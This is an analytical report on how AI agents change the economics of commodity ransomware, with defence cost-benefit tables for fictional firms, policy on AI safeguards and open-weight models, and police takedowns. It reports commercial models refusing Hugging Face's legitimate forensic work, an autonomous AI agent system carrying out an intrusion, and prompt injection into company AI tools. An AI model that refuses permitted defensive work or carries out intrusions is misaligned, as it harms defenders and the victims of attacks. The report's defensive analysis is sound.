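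Victims have less reason to trust a newcomer's promises, because a newcomer has less of a reputation to lose. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that the security consultancy S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, and that outcomes became less predictable. Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity Check Point observed, the lowest concentration in Check Point's records. No group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. If agents help more people enter the trade, they will also add to the number of criminals whose promises victims don't trust.

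Crowding would explain why income stayed flat in 2025 while listed victims rose by half. On those figures, the average listed victim brought in about a third less than in 2024. The fall could have other causes, such as better backups and police pressure, both of which Chainalysis mentions.

Chainalysis provides one good piece of evidence on the other side. It found that ransomware income ran above average in the 30 days after brokers received unusually large payments. This suggests that extra access turns into extra income, at least in the short run. But broker payments and ransomware income could both rise because a large group was having a busy month.

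Small firms could also offset the crowding by giving criminals new victims to attack. Corsin Camichel, who founded the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers are shifting from large companies to small and medium ones on the assumption that "smaller victims pay faster". They may be right. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the ransomware group Akira attacked record numbers of mid-sized firms at low cost. Akira demanded less than groups that pursue large companies, but its victims paid more often than average. Sophos also found that firms with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before the criminals encrypted anything, compared with 46% among larger firms.

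Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024, about what Penfold might be able to pay, to $59,556 in 2025. If small firms were supplying much of the growth, the median should have fallen. Either small firms have been refusing to pay or their payments are harder to trace. Criminals seem to be attacking more firms like Penfold without yet collecting much from them.

### An estimate for one attempt

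The profit formula can show how much the payment rate matters compared with the savings from agents. Take a victim who would pay $60,000 if it paid at all, which is close to the Chainalysis median for 2025. As before, assume that an attempt costs $4,200 without agents, that 54% of attempts reach something valuable, and that the ransomware group takes 20% of the ransom. Laundering fees would lower every result and are left out because current ones are unknown. The other three inputs vary:

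| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of the cost | 40% | 55% | 70% | The range suggested by the leaked payroll evidence |
| Share of that labour agents remove | 30% | 60% | 90% | A guess, from agents that need constant help to agents that need almost none |
| Share of victims who pay | 15% | 25% | 48% | Coveware for data theft alone in spring 2026; a middle value per attack; Sophos for encrypted data |

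In the middle case agents remove 33% of the cost (0.55 × 0.6), which leaves $2,814. The expected profit is:

$$0.54 \times 0.25 \times (0.8 \times \$60{,}000) - \$2{,}814 = \$3{,}666$$

Without agents it would have been $2,280, so agents raise the profit by 61%. That is a much larger gain than the 3% in the first example, where the victim would have paid $170,404 and victims paid more than half the time. Changing one input at a time and leaving the other two at their middle values gives:

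| Input changed | Profit at its low value | Profit at its high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share | $3,288 | $4,044 | $756 |
| Labour agents remove | $2,973 | $4,359 | $1,386 |
| Share who pay | $1,074 | $9,628 | $8,554 |

The payment rate affects the affiliate's profit about six times as much as how good the agents are. Its range is wide because it covers cases from pure data theft to encryption, but even a range of 20% to 30% would change the profit by $2,592, nearly twice as much as the agents do. If the share of victims who pay fell from 25% to just under 20%, the whole gain from agents would disappear. The affiliate makes $192 an attempt when all three inputs are low and $10,888 when all three are high.

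Attacking Penfold, which might pay $12,000, loses $1,518 in the middle case. Penfold looked like a reasonable target earlier only because the calculation assumed that 56% of victims pay. With the largest savings in the table, attacking firms like Penfold breaks even if 30% of them pay. That rate is possible if small firms pay more often than large ones.

The weakest assumption may be the $4,200, which dates from 2021. If an attempt with agents cost $700 in total, attacking Penfold would earn about $600 even at a 25% payment rate. The September 2026 campaign got footholds in online shops for much less than $700. However, nobody has shown that its operator was paid, or that the novice who breached 14 companies was.

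These are also profits per attempt, and agents may have a larger effect on the number of attempts. An affiliate who made ten attempts at a profit of $1,074 each would earn $10,740, far more than one attempt without agents brings in, even though only 15% of victims pay. Each affiliate therefore has good reason to attack more firms. If they all do, they may drive down the payment rate for one another, and affiliates as a group could make many more attempts for the same total income, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

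### What victims lose

Criminal income is a poor guide to harm, because a victim who refuses to pay still has to find out what happened, rebuild its systems and do without them in the meantime. Sophos (2026) puts the average recovery cost at $1,700,200, excluding any ransom. Multiplying that by the 8,000 victims listed in 2025 gives $13.6 billion, about 17 times what Chainalysis traced to the criminals.

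The multiplication is very rough. The Sophos survey included no firms with fewer than 100 employees, and a few very costly attacks can raise an average a lot. Some listed victims lost only data and had little to rebuild, and some were not real victims. But even if the true average were a quarter as high, the total would be $3.4 billion, four times the criminals' income. The 2025 attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover did an estimated $2.5 billion of damage, three times that year's traced ransom payments worldwide.

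Agents could do a great deal of damage without making crime any more profitable. Suppose recovery would cost Penfold $40,000. In the middle case above, an affiliate who attacks Penfold can expect to lose $1,518, while Penfold can expect to lose $21,600 in recovery costs (0.54 × $40,000) plus $1,620 in ransom. A newcomer who overestimates the chance of being paid may attack many firms like Penfold before giving up, and cheap agents make those attacks easier to afford.

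When fewer victims pay, whether because of better backups or the payment bans that some governments favour, criminals have less to gain from future attacks but can treat current victims more harshly. Arete says some groups have responded to refusals to pay by contacting victims' employees and customers. In the Semperis survey, 37% of organisations reported threats against employees' families or friends, and a quarter said an employee or relative had needed medical or psychological treatment because of threats.

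## Which defences are worth their cost to an organisation

A firm can lose a great deal to an intruder who earns nothing, so it should judge a defence by how much the defence saves the firm. The attacker's costs still matter, because they affect how often anyone attacks.

### Two tests

The cost test is whether a defence saves more in a year than it costs:

$$\text{yearly chance of an incident} \times \text{average loss} \times \text{share of loss avoided} > \text{yearly cost}$$

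The labour test is whether a defence still works when the attacker's labour is nearly free. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that security has relied for over a decade on a shortage of skilled attackers. Several layers of protection kept a firm fairly safe because attackers couldn't afford to work through every layer at every target, but with agents they may be able to.

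If a victim would pay $60,000, the affiliate in the middle case expects to make $2,280 per attempt without agents and $3,666 with them. A defence that adds $2,000 of tedious work to each attempt would cut the profit without agents to $280, so most criminals would go elsewhere. But if agents do 60% of that work, the defence adds only $800 and leaves a profit of $2,866. A defence that halves the chance of reaching anything valuable, from 54% to 27%, would cut the affiliate's profit to $426 even with agents.

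A very cheap defence can be worth having even if it fails the labour test, and some that pass can be too expensive.

### The 37% rule

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed the best-known rule for security budgets in 2002. Let $v$ be the chance of a successful attack if the firm spends nothing more, and $L$ the loss. If the firm spends $z$, the chance falls to $S(z,v)$, and the net benefit is:

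$$(v - S(z,v))\,L - z$$

*Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that a firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Suppose the expected loss is $18,000 a year, and spending $z$ dollars reduces it to $18,000/(1 + z/2{,}000)$. The best budget is $4,000, which reduces the expected loss to $6,000. Spending another $2,000 would reduce it by only $1,500 more.

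That budget is 22% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of such curves, the best budget never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Other mathematicians later extended the result to many more curves. Gordon, Loeb and a colleague restated the rule for AI-driven attacks in September 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026).

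The rule doesn't hold for every defence. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers threats that a firm can eliminate completely if it spends enough. The best budget can then be up to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. If spending $17,000 would steadily reduce an $18,000 expected loss to nothing, each dollar would save about $1.06, so the firm should spend the full $17,000.

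The model includes only the effect of security spending on an attack's chance of success, but Willemson points out that such spending can also make an attack more expensive. The model also treats the risk as fixed, although a firm can update its estimates. The University of Maryland lists extreme uncertainty about the chance of a breach among the problems that budget-setters face. If estimates of that chance differ fourfold, the spending limit of 37% of the expected loss also differs fourfold.

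### Keeping intruders out

Most ransomware gets in through systems that let staff work remotely. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), an insurer's analysis of its own claims, found that 87% of ransomware claims in 2025 began with a remote-access service and none began with email. More than half of the remote-access cases involved devices from one manufacturer, SonicWall. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that another insurer, Coalition, traced 38% of its ransomware cases to software flaws and 27% to stolen credentials.

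Promptly patching exposed systems deals with many of those flaws. Once a firm fixes a flaw, attackers have to find another way in, even if agents make their labour free. Agents also make fast patching more valuable, because they can check the whole internet for firms that are late to patch. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates raced to use newly published flaws before firms had installed the fixes.

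Switching off remote access that nobody needs is even cheaper. Coalition found that organisations were three to four times as likely to have an incident if the login page for their VPN, which connects remote staff to the office network, was open to the internet. But larger firms are more likely to have such pages, and they suffer more incidents anyway. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives Coalition's yearly claims rate as 5.72% for firms with revenue above $100 million and 1.21% for those below $25 million. If 80% of the exposed firms were large and only 10% of the others were, size alone would produce a nearly threefold difference. The real effect of size is probably smaller, because few of Coalition's customers are that large, but closing the page won't necessarily cut a firm's risk by two thirds.

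Phishing-resistant login makes stolen passwords much less useful. With ordinary two-factor login, an employee types in a code from a phone, and a fake website can pass that code on to the real one. A passkey is a secret stored on a phone or laptop that works only with the genuine site, so the employee has nothing to type into a fake one. Making more attempts doesn't help the attacker much. Even against an ordinary login page, one operator's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.

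Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes a study in which the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations' answers about their security with their insurance claims. Nearly all of them had two-factor login, so having it no longer distinguished safer firms from others. Firms that required phishing-resistant login on every account did better, but they were probably careful in many other ways too, so the login method may explain only part of the difference. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), only 47% of businesses used any kind of two-factor login.

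Passkeys protect the login but not what comes after it. A website gives a logged-in user a token so they don't have to log in again for every page, and a thief who steals the token doesn't need the passkey. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of these tokens from a single supplier. The Midnight Blizzard group tricked people into approving its access through a genuine sign-in process. Passkeys still pass the labour test, but agents have good reason to look for tokens instead.

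### Limiting how far they get

A firm can give each account only the access it needs and make its tokens expire quickly. Both measures reduce what an attacker gains from a stolen credential, but AI agents weaken one measure more than the other.

Short-lived credentials work best against criminals who are slow to resell stolen access. A token that expires in an hour is useless to the buyer if a broker takes a week to sell it. Expiry does much less to stop an agent that uses the token immediately. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen credential to create others, so they kept access after the victim replaced the original.

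Narrow permissions still help against a fast intruder, since working faster doesn't let an agent create administrators with a token that lacks that permission. The agent may find a more powerful credential, but it has to look for one and may set off an alarm doing so. The main drawback of narrow permissions is that staff sometimes can't open something they need.

Network separation puts barriers between groups of machines, so an intruder on the bookkeeper's laptop can't go straight to the factory's controls. It can also limit the damage. At-Bay paid an average of $510,000 on ransomware claims that involved business interruption and $168,000 on those that didn't. Separation can't be credited with the whole difference, which also reflects the victim's size, backups and luck.

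There is little evidence that network separation alone stops a strong agent. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's separated test network in every completed run, although a mistake in the router's settings helped. Separation remains useful when agents do the intruder's labour if the barriers block traffic, but agents cancel most of the benefit if the barriers only force a longer route.

### Backups and stolen data

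Backups make a firm less likely to pay a ransom, though they don't make an intrusion harder. If the firm can rebuild its systems, the attacker has little to charge for except a promise not to release stolen data. AI agents can't change this by making the attacker's labour cheaper, as long as the attacker can't reach the backups.

A French-speaking activist described by Anthropic tampered with one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would let the activist back in. Shelley Ma, who leads incident response at Coalition's sister company, told Help Net Security that firms should isolate their backups from the main network, protect them with separate credentials and rehearse a full restoration. In the DSIT survey, 74% of businesses said they backed up data to a cloud service, but an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to reach many of those copies.

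A record 86% of Coalition's clients hit by ransomware refused to pay in 2025, which Coalition (2026) attributes to backups and response planning. At-Bay's figure was 68%. Both companies also supply negotiators, and the victims differ, so it is uncertain how much backups contributed.

Coalition's figures suggest a rough limit on the further savings from better backups. Attacks that combined encryption with data theft cost an average of $299,000, while those that involved only theft cost $205,000. If perfect backups made the encryption harmless, they would save at most the $94,000 difference, or 31%. They might save the whole $138,000 average cost of an attack that only encrypts data, but would save nothing when criminals only steal it. Weighting these savings by how common each type of attack is gives an overall saving of about a third. Keeping fewer sensitive records would reduce much of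 the remaining loss, because an intruder can't steal records the firm has deleted.

### Fifteen minutes

Round-the-clock monitoring raises the chance that somebody catches an intruder in time. At-Bay's best evidence comes from attacks by Akira, the ransomware group behind more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025. About two thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends. About 60% of the victims had leading software for detecting intruders on individual machines, but every victim that escaped encryption also had people monitoring that software at all hours.

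That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Every firm that escaped would still have had monitoring if Akira had attacked 40 monitored firms and encrypted 30 of them. But At-Bay's claims may also leave out some successes, because an attack that monitoring stops in the first few minutes may never lead to a claim. At-Bay sells this kind of monitoring, and none of its customers for the service filed an Akira claim in 2025, but it doesn't say how many of them Akira attacked.

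Speed is a bigger problem. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection software, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. At-Bay describes an attack in which an intruder with stolen VPN credentials began probing 126 machines at 2:10 in the morning. At-Bay's team noticed within 10 minutes and cut the intruder off within 15. A response that quick would stop the average criminal before they reached a second machine, but it would be much too slow to stop the fastest.

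Agents will probably let more intruders work that fast. Monitoring passes the labour test only if software can isolate a machine without waiting for a person. Marsh McLennan's study supports this, since firms that let their detection software block threats had fewer breaches than firms that only received alerts.

Decoys are fake accounts, files or machines that no employee has any reason to use, so any activity on them is suspicious. They make exploring a network riskier for an intruder. If 5 of 50 saved passwords are fake and an intruder tries 10 at random, the chance of using at least one fake is 69%. The risk remains when the intruder is an AI agent, and may be greater, because agents try many things quickly and have fallen for decoys in tests. However, agents may learn to recognise decoys, and an alarm is useless if nobody responds to it. There is no good measurement of how much decoys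 reduce losses.

Signature-based detection looks for malicious programs that security companies have seen before. Attackers have to rebuild their tools to avoid it, but agents can now do this automatically, so it adds little labour for a capable attacker. One of the Midnight Blizzard group's programs also froze security updates on the victim's machine, so new signatures never arrived. Signatures are still worth having, because they come with most business computers and stop criminals who reuse old tools.

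### A manufacturer with 200 employees

Harbour Ceramics, also fictional, makes the tiles that Penfold sells. It has 200 employees and yearly revenue of $40 million. To apply the cost test, it needs an estimate of its risk, but the available estimates differ widely.

Coalition's rate of ransomware claims in 2025 was 0.32%. In At-Bay's data, firms of Harbour's size had about twice the average rate and manufacturers had 2.2 times the average. Multiplying these gives 1.4%, though this may count some of the same risk twice. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical firm's yearly chance of a significant incident at 9.3% and applies a factor of 0.67 to firms of Harbour's size, which gives 6.2%. Cyentia counts many kinds of incident besides ransomware, and its estimate is deliberately high because it covers only organisations that have had an incident at some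 time. In the DSIT survey, 1% of British businesses of all sizes reported ransomware, down from 3% a year earlier. A rate of 3% is a reasonable middle value for Harbour.

The average loss is less uncertain. At-Bay puts it at $586,000 for ransomware at firms of this size, including an allowance for costs still to come. Cyentia gives a median of $357,000 for firms with revenue under $100 million, with one incident in twenty costing more than $9.1 million. Those two numbers alone imply an average of at least $616,000:

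$$0.05 \times \$9{,}100{,}000 + 0.45 \times \$357{,}000 \approx \$616{,}000$$

Harbour has a 3% chance each year of an intrusion that would cost it $600,000, so its expected loss is $18,000 a year. The prices in the table assume that staff time costs $50 an hour and that monitoring costs $10 a month for each of 250 computers. Login protection stops two thirds of the attacks that Coalition traces to stolen credentials, and patching stops two thirds of those it traces to software flaws. Backups save the third calculated above, and the remaining savings are guesses.

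| Defence, best value first | Yearly cost | Share of loss avoided | Yearly saving | Incident rate at which it pays | Does it work against agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested offline backups | $3,000 | 33% | $6,000 | 1.5% | Yes, but not against data theft |
| Fast patching of exposed systems | $2,400 | 25% | $4,500 | 1.6% | Yes, and delay becomes riskier |
| Phishing-resistant login | $2,000 | 18% | $3,240 | 1.9% | Yes, except against stolen tokens |
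| Decoys | $400 | 3% | $540 | 2.2% | Yes, if somebody responds |
| Limited, short-lived credentials | $1,500 | 10% | $1,800 | 2.5% | Limits yes, expiry partly |
| Network separation | $8,000 | 20% | $3,600 | 6.7% | Only if it really blocks traffic |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | $30,000 | 50% | $9,000 | 10% | Only with automatic blocking |

Signature-based detection isn't in the table because Harbour's computers already include it.

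The savings overlap, so Harbour can't add them up. Patching and the login measure close different ways in and together avoid 43% of the loss. Backups then save a third of the remaining loss. Together, the three measures cost $7,400 and save about $11,160. That cost is 41% of the expected loss, which exceeds the 37% rule's limit even though each measure pays for itself. Gordon and Loeb based the rule on smooth curves, which Harbour's savings don't follow because it buys whole measures.

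Monitoring would cost Harbour more than it saves. Without other measures, it would pay for itself if the chance of an incident reached 10%. But after the three cheaper measures, Harbour's expected loss is only $6,840, and halving that saves $3,420. For monitoring to pay for itself then, the chance of an incident before any measures would have to rise from 3% to about 26%, nearly nine times as high. The number of listed ransomware victims rose by half in 2025. If the chance of an incident grew at that pace, it would reach 26% in five to six years. If agents let criminals make ten times as many attempts with the same success rate, it would pass 26% immediately.

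Which defences are worth buying depends more on the estimated risk than on most of the prices. If the risk is 1.4%, even the three best measures are not quite worth their cost, while at 6% all three easily are. Monitoring is not worth its cost at either level of risk, even if Harbour buys nothing else. The order of the top three is less certain than the large gap between them and monitoring.

Harbour still has a decent case for buying monitoring. A $9.1 million loss could bankrupt the firm, so it may reasonably pay more than the average saving to avoid one. Insurance can cover part of that loss, but it won't bring back customers who have found another supplier. The calculation also leaves out harm to Harbour's customers, who may suffer when the firm can't deliver or when someone publishes their data. The incident rates come from firms that already had some defences, so they are a poor guide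 to the risk for a firm with none.

### Harbour's own AI agents

Suppose 60 of Harbour's employees use an AI assistant that reads mail and opens company files. Harbour first needs a list of which assistants people use and what each can access, as Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) recommends. In the DSIT survey, 31% of British businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had any process for managing its security risks.

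Each assistant should have its own credentials instead of using an employee's. Harbour can then switch off a hijacked assistant without locking out the employee. Its logs will also show whether the assistant or the employee took each action, though somebody still has to read them.

Narrow permissions matter most for an assistant that reads messages from outsiders. CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Narrow permissions still work when an attacker's agent can make many attempts with little human labour, because no number of emails can make an assistant use a permission it doesn't have. Telling the assistant to ignore suspicious messages is a weaker defence, because the agent can keep rewording a message until one version works.

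The cost of an approval rule is mostly employees' time. If each of the 60 employees has to approve ten actions a week, at 20 seconds each, they spend 160 hours a year on approvals. At $50 an hour that is $8,000, so the rule would have to prevent 44% of Harbour's expected loss to be worthwhile. Requiring approval only for payments and large exports might mean one approval per employee a week. That would cost $800 a year and would need to prevent only about 4% of the loss. People also pay more attention to approval requests when they see one a week instead of ten.

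A spending limit on API keys is easier to justify. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for three weeks. At $524 a day, the highest estimate for Sela's case, three weeks of use would cost the key's owner about $11,000. A limit of $50 a day would cut the bill to $1,050, and reaching the limit on the first day would probably alert the firm. The limit will also occasionally stop legitimate work. Anthropic advises firms to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their main systems, since attackers value them just as highly. Nobody has measured how much any of these controls reduces losses.

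### Agents as defenders

Agents can also make defence cheaper. They defended some simulated networks for under $3 each. If they did as well at Harbour as on the simulated networks, $30,000 could be a very high price for monitoring.

False alarms may be the greater expense. Harbour takes in about $160,000 per working day. If a defending agent wrongly shuts down the order system for a day, and the lost profit is a tenth of that revenue, the mistake costs $16,000, nearly as much as Harbour expects to lose to intruders in the year. A sensible policy would let an agent isolate a laptop on its own but require a person's approval before it shuts down a server the business depends on.

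Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to use attacking agents too, to find weak points before criminals do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's test network cost $168, so a monthly test at that price would cost $2,016 a year in model use. Somebody would still have to fix what the agent found, and the agent could damage working systems. Zhuo and colleagues would keep such agents on audited test networks and use the findings to train defensive agents for everyone else. That arrangement would suit a firm like Harbour better than running its own attacks.

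### Who will do the work

Small organisations may have nobody to do any of this, which is a strong objection to in-house monitoring. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 8,736 hours a year, or about $437,000 at $50 an hour, so even a $30,000 monitoring service is much cheaper.

The objection is weaker against the best measures in the table. Patching, login and backup tests would take Harbour's staff 112 hours a year, just over two hours a week. The difficulty is making sure somebody does them every week. Marsh McLennan's study found that automated patching stood out for reducing risk because it removed manual steps. The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) finds that mid-sized firms, especially in finance, may lag in security relative to their risk, so Harbour may not do the work even though it has more staff than Penfold.

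Penfold can justify spending much less. Coalition's rate and average loss for firms with revenue under $25 million imply an expected loss of $932 a year from all kinds of cyber claim. Chubb's figures for American firms under $99 million imply $1,973. Insured losses leave out whatever the customer pays first, so the true figures are somewhat higher. Even so, a perfect defence would be worth only 19 to 39 hours of someone's time a year. That could cover automatic updates, passkeys and a backup that is normally disconnected, but not a security employee.

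In the DSIT survey, 44% of businesses with fewer than ten employees had an external security provider, up from 39% the year before. A provider spreads one expert's time over many customers, but it also has access to all of them. A criminal who breaks into the provider may reach Penfold without attacking it directly, so the provider's account needs a passkey and narrow permissions too.

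## What AI companies, police and governments can do, and at what cost

Penfold and a great many firms like it can't justify spending more than a few days a year on security. AI companies, police forces and governments can protect many of these firms at once by making the attackers' business harder. These measures also cost money, and much of the cost falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

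An AI company can train its models to refuse harmful requests, monitor an account's activity for suspicious patterns, and ban the account. Refusals alone are a weak defence because a request to explore a network looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security tester, whereas monitoring covers the whole sequence of requests. Forum members' complaints suggest that these safeguards slow criminals down, especially the less skilled ones. Anthropic also shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies, which may make it harder for a banned attacker to start again elsewhere.

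The sooner a ban comes, the more it costs the attacker. If a replacement account costs $50, bans add about $2.40 a day when the provider takes three weeks to notice the attacker, and $50 a day when it takes one day. The operator in Sela's case spent $238 to $524 a day on models, so even daily bans would have raised that bill by only 10% to 21%. The interruptions might hurt the attacker more than the expense, since a successful break-in in the September campaign typically took 23 hours.

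Identity checks make each ban more expensive for the criminal. If a provider required proof of identity, and a replacement account cost $500 as a result, daily bans would roughly double or triple what the criminal spends on the model. Honest customers would also have to submit documents and wait for approval, and some would have no acceptable documents.

A stolen key gets around the check because the provider has already approved its owner. Strict checks could make stolen keys more valuable, and the owners bear the cost of the theft. Forlini reports that attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, in October 2026, affecting 1.4% of its users. The attackers spent those users' money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

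Providers also ban or block the wrong people. Suppose 100,000 accounts do security work and 100 of them belong to criminals. A monitor that flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else will flag 90 criminals and 999 honest users. The provider can pay staff to review all 1,089 accounts, or it can block them automatically and rely on honest users to complain.

A company can also keep its strongest model from most customers. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 but sells Fable 5 to the public, and both run on the same underlying model. According to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, Fable adds classifiers (programs that screen requests) and fallbacks for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity.

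Anthropic says its safeguards greatly limit what the models will do for an attacker. The safeguards may explain why Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either model, but price may be another reason. Fable cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $50 per million written, and criminals were already using cheaper models to break into companies. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

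Governments can also impose restrictions, which may be much blunter. The American government forced Fable offline three days after it went on sale, and everyone who had started to rely on it lost access. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to keep strong models from criminals could divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. Repairs make a system safer from all intruders, whichever model they use.

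### Hugging Face, July 2026

The clearest example of safeguards hindering a defender comes from a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous agent system broke in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm.

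The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened, which meant giving them large amounts of real attack material. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the team ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

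Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work. It also reported that OpenAI had admitted its own models drove the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. Customer bans and identity checks could not have stopped the intruder, because it was a developer's own system. Hugging Face had assumed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model.

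The refusals probably did Hugging Face little harm, because it had the staff and hardware to switch models quickly. A company with fewer resources might have lost days while an intruder was still in its systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

AI providers could reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. Hugging Face or a security company could prove its identity once and then get fuller help in an emergency. Penfold would never apply for approval itself, but the firm it calls after a break-in might. Approving defenders seems a better use of identity checks than demanding documents from every customer, though it would give criminals a good reason to steal approved accounts.

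SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He pointed to 15 critical security bugs that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed after, he said, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. His argument is a good one for reading logs and fixing bugs, which open-weight models already do well, but much weaker for taking over a defended network, where the best closed models have been well ahead.

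### Whether to restrict open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, a large group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

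Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined the signatories over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but said in a statement soon afterwards that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 without stopping criminals from using it.

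Anthropic wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. It says it is very difficult to add lasting safeguards to open-weight models, so if developers couldn't release models that failed, the tests would probably restrict open-weight models more than closed ones. Anthropic also doubts that wide access to models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, but its main example is biological weapons, where it fears that defence would take years longer than attack.

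Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones, and many of the signatories sell the chips and hosting that open-weight models need. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain by financial interest.

In commodity intrusion, the defenders' advantage depends on who they are. Hugging Face could start using an open-weight model within hours, and security companies can build products on one. Penfold benefits only if it buys such a product, whereas a single criminal who gets a model working can use it against thousands of firms like Penfold. The letter is therefore more convincing about large companies than about the firms that commodity intruders increasingly attack.

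Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the principle. Nobody can recall GLM 5.2, so new rules could affect only later models. The leading open-weight developers are also Chinese. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in the same speech in July, and that China has not decided how to balance them. Anthropic accepts that testing would work only if China took part. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

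The dispute continued in December 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### How long a takedown lasts

Police can arrest criminals, seize their servers and web addresses, or target the services many of them share. The best measurements of these tactics' effects are several years old and concern booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared the timing of police action with the number of attacks, which they counted partly with a network of decoy machines.

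According to a summary of the study by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and prison sentences had no widespread effect because attackers in other countries ignored them. The FBI's seizure of 15 booters in December 2018 had a much more noticeable effect.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic from an internet exchange and two network providers, found only a temporary fall in attacks after the same seizure. Three days after losing its old address, one booter was attracting plenty of visitors at a new one that somebody had registered six months earlier and left unused. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes a larger effort that began in late 2022. Police seized 49 booter addresses, then another 13 in May 2023, and set up deceptive sites of their own. According to the paper, attacks recovered within a few weeks.

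*Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research on takedowns of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The research found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those that included seizures did best in the long term.

Police can also try to deter people from committing a first offence. The University of Cambridge says the booter research suggests that targeted online messages could be a potent way to prevent crime, and that the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency have used the findings. Messages are cheap and can reach a teenager who might rent a booter, but they are less likely to deter an experienced ransomware affiliate.

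### The operations of 2026

The 2026 operations targeted several services that commodity intruders depend on. In November, police from nine countries acted against the malicious programs Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes them as tools that give ransomware gangs a way into company networks. StealC collects passwords, as did the program that came with the pirated game in the Penfold example. The police seized 235 servers, according to *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026).

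If one in a thousand of the 6.4 million credentials opened a company's network, they included 6,400 ways in, nearly as many as the ransomware victims listed in 2025. Finding the credentials protects those companies only if somebody warns them and they change the passwords. The Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports a more direct remedy, the cleaning of 681 websites that Gootloader's operators had infected to spread the malware.

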